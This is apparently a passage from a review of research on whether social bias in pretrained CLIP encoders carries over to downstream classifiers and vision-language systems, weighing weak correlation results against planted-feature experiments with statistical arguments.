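The models may also have differed too little in the factors that most affect bias. Their designers varied the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training, but *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* found that bias in CLIP models depends mainly on which dataset they were trained on and how its creators filtered it.

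The bias score also depended heavily on the test photographs. Ramos and colleagues sorted the photographs by content and found that models' overall gender bias had a correlation of 0.59 with their bias on watermarked pictures, −0.01 with their bias on sports pictures, and −0.12 with their bias on pictures with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to a model's bias on a task that uses only some kinds of picture.

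### Why convergence would erase inheritance

Ramos and colleagues think that the correlations are weak because the ten systems became nearly identical. Phi-3 is frozen, so every connector has to convert its CLIP model's output into the same kind of input. If training succeeded completely, all ten connectors would give Phi-3 the same representation of a photograph, and the systems would give the same answers with the same bias. Replacing a biased CLIP model with an unbiased one would then change nothing, so inheritance would be zero, and any remaining differences in the scores would be noise. Wang and Russakovsky's biased and control encoders converged in a similar way once they had enough fine-tuning data.

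To test this, Ramos and colleagues used each model to compute the similarity of every pair of photographs, then compared these similarities between models. The average agreement rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP models to 0.994 after the connectors.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of mostly positive numbers. Suppose two models' lists are completely unrelated, but both have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Their cosine similarity is

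$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.06^2} = 0.994.$$

The rise could therefore mean only that the connectors give Phi-3 more similar inputs for all photographs. Subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists would rule this out. Even if the agreement is real for most pairs of photographs, the systems could still respond differently to one small feature, such as a logo.

### Reconciling weak correlations with planted features

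The yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted in the pretraining data clearly affected classifiers built on the encoder. The table shows how much the correlation studies vary in design.

| Study | Adaptation | Same measure before and after | Correlated across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | No | Occupations; identity terms | 0.43; 0.59 |
| Mackraz and colleagues | Prompting | Yes | Occupations | At least 0.94 |
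| Sivakumar and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Yes | Occupations | 0.98–0.99 |
| Ghate and colleagues | None | Closely related | Images or texts | 0.83 on average |
| Ramos and colleagues | Connector only | No | Ten models | At most 0.61 |

The contrast arises partly because a planted association makes encoders differ far more than they do naturally. Suppose each point of bias in an encoder adds 0.3 points to the bias of the classifier built on it, and other influences on the classifier have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a planted feature makes two encoders differ by 40 points, their classifiers differ by 12, which is easy to detect. If released encoders differ naturally with a standard deviation of 3 points, the bias their classifiers inherit has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, and the correlation is $0.9/\sqrt{0.9^2 + 2^2} = 0.41$. Ten models would usually be too few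 to detect this correlation, even though bias carries over at the same rate in both cases.

Social bias scores also combine many associations, while a planted-feature experiment tests only the feature the researchers changed. Suppose a gender bias score averages ten associations that are equally variable and uncorrelated across models, and a downstream task depends on only one of them. Even if that association carries over perfectly, the correlation between the score and the downstream bias is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32.

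The amount of the network that researchers retrain has a less consistent effect. Prompting preserves the pattern of bias without changing any weights, but instruction tuning, which does change them, also preserves it. Ramos and colleagues froze the whole encoder and found little connection between bias before and after adaptation, because a two-layer connector trained on more than half a million captioned images can discard much more than a linear probe can.

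The content of the adaptation data seems to matter more, as it did in the image experiments. The biographies were full of words that reveal gender, and a network could learn the same gaps from them without pretraining. When Steed and colleagues deleted all mentions of the identity groups, the biases from pretraining persisted, as they did with the yellow squares, which never appeared in the downstream photographs.
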